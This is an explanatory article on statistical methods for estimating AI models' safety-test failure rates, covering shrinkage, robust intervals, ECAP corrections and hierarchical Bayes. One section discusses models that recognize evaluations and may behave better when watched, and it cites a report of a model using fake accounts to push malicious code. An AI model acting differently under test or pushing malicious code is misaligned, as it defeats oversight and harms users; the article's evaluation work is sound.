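If a model took the test only once, its posterior needs no further correction for the fact that it passed. An outsider who sees only the released models can't estimate the prior, but could use a conditional likelihood if they know the pass mark.

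When a model fails a safety test, developers may train it further and test it again instead of discarding it. If they reuse the same prompts, or train on similar ones, the model may improve more on the test than elsewhere, and that difference is measurement bias.

### Intervals that allow for a wrong prior

Exceedance probabilities depend on the tails of the prior, where an analyst with 20 models has hardly any data. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) proves that a nominal 95% interval based on a normal prior can contain the true value as little as 74% of the time if the real distribution has the same variance but a different shape.

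Intervals around shrunken estimates can miss the true values of candidates far from the group average, because shrinkage moves those estimates a long way. For each amount of shrinkage, Armstrong and colleagues find the distribution of true values that makes the intervals fail most often. They then widen the intervals until even this worst case has 95% coverage. The calculation needs only the variance of the true values, but it can also use the fourth moment, which reflects how heavy the tails are. If the true values are normal, using the fourth moment makes these robust intervals nearly as short as the ordinary ones.

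The risk is greatest when shrinkage is strong. At a reliability of 0.66, as in the constructed example, their equations give the ordinary interval a worst-case coverage of about 94%, and the robust interval is only about 5% wider. At a reliability of 0.2, the worst-case coverage is about 88%. These figures assume normal errors of equal size, which is only roughly true for failure rates, since a model with few failures has a smaller sampling error. Robust intervals should matter most for short tests, such as expensive ones with only a few dozen runs per model, because shrinkage is stronger there.

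The coverage guarantee holds on average across the group, not for each model. With 20 models, 95% average coverage allows one interval to miss the true value, and it could be the safest-looking model's interval every time. Armstrong and colleagues accept this because people who use shrinkage have already chosen good results for the group over protection for each member. That reasoning suits a regulator who monitors all 20 models better than a developer who will release only one.

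### Small probabilities and relative error

An error of one percentage point matters much more at a failure rate of 1% than at 26%. *Irrational Exuberance* (James, Radchenko and Rava, 2019) proposes a correction for estimated probabilities that takes this into account. Its example is an investor who buys only bonds with an estimated default risk of 0.001. In the paper's simulation, the estimates are unbiased for every bond, but because of the winner's curse, the bonds in this portfolio default at a rate of 0.004.

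Their method, called ECAP, adapts Tweedie's formula to estimates that lie between 0 and 1. If p̂ is the estimate and γ describes how noisy it is, then

posterior mean = p̂ + γ × [p̂(1 − p̂) × (slope of log density at p̂) + 1 − 2p̂].

For a failure rate measured on 500 prompts, γ is about 0.002. Where the density of estimates is flat, the formula adds about 0.2 percentage points to a small rate, so a rate of 1% rises to about 1.2% and a rate of 0.1% triples to about 0.3%.

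James and colleagues then go beyond the posterior mean. For a small true rate p and a published estimate c, they measure the error as (p − c)/c, so a true risk of 1% published as 0.01% counts as an error of 99. To minimize the expected square of this error, the analyst should publish

c = posterior mean + posterior variance / posterior mean.

With a beta prior, this equals (x + a + 1)/(N + a + b + 1), the same as adding one more prompt on which the model failed. In the constructed example, the estimate for the model with 5 failures rises from 2.02% to 2.15%. The effect can be much larger when there is little data and the estimate is very low.

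The result is deliberately too high on average, so it isn't a forecast of the number of failures. It suits a developer who thinks that understating a small risk by some factor is worse than overstating it by the same factor. ECAP also needs many estimates to calculate the slope of their density, so 20 models would be too few. It would work better with a classifier's risk estimates for thousands of outputs.

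### When a model recognizes the test

All these corrections assume that the test measures the behavior people care about. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than in real use, which would bias the measurement. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

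Suppose a model suspects a test in a share q of the cases. Then

measured failure rate = q × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − q) × (rate when not suspicious).

If q is 96% and the measured rate is 1%, all the failures could have occurred in the other 4% of cases. The failure rate when the model suspects nothing could then be anywhere from zero to 1%/0.04, or 25%. In a test with 500 prompts, the model would suspect nothing on only about 20, and even if it failed on none of them, the 95% upper limit on that failure rate would be 14%.

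The 96% figure measures suspicion, which doesn't always change behavior. When it does, the behavior could get better or worse. A model that believes nothing is real may take less care. In the four security incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was actually connected.

Shrinkage can make this problem worse. If the whole comparison group has this bias, the correction pulls each estimate toward a figure that is too favorable. If newer models recognize tests more often, the growing bias will look like progress in a regression on release date. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or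 because they recognized the evaluation.

To correct for the bias, an analyst needs evidence from outside the test, most obviously from monitoring real use. If several earlier models had failed three times as often in use as in testing, the analyst could raise a new model's estimated failure rate by a similar factor and widen its interval. But detecting rare failures takes a lot of monitoring, and monitoring has gaps. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before deployment, monitor in use and investigate after an incident.

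### What developers publish

No AI developer is known to publish shrunken estimates of its models' failure rates, and the safety documents discussed here contain none. No one has surveyed this systematically, so an example may exist.

AI developers report safety results as plain rates and verbal judgments. Anthropic, for example, reported that one kind of unwanted behavior by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes how the company gets from such numbers to a risk category, which he calls "a function of vibes". He agrees with most of the decisions, including the tentative rating of misalignment risk as low, but wants the company to state what result would have led to a different decision. For risks that a test can measure as a rate, the company could meet part of this demand by fixing a limit in advance and reporting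 the probability that the true rate exceeds it (the exceedance probability).

Developers use comparison groups informally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in part, that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is in effect a prior based on models from the same developer. The report also acknowledges that the argument would be undermined if a model's tendencies changed suddenly with scale, or if models recognized evaluations more often than the company believes.

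Hierarchical Bayesian models, an existing tool for this kind of discounting, extend empirical Bayes by treating the prior's mean and spread as uncertain too, so their intervals are wider when there are few models. They can also include several levels, such as prompts within topics and models within developers. HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, is one such framework for AI evaluations. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) used hierarchical Bayesian regressions to analyze ratings of AI tutors' teaching quality, rather than safety, because each participant rated several systems and those ratings weren't independent.

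*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a simpler Bayesian method for reporting model results. The method uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and gives posterior means with intervals. Analysts can reuse earlier evidence where they can justify it. The paper recommends calling two models different only if their intervals don't overlap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It presents a tool that uses conventional intervals for evaluations with small samples, and it leaves a Bayesian version for later.

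Developers could publish more useful results without settling on a prior. If they reported the number of failures and prompts for every model they tested, including candidates they didn't release, readers could choose their own comparison group and calculate the chance that a model's true failure rate exceeds the limit they care about.
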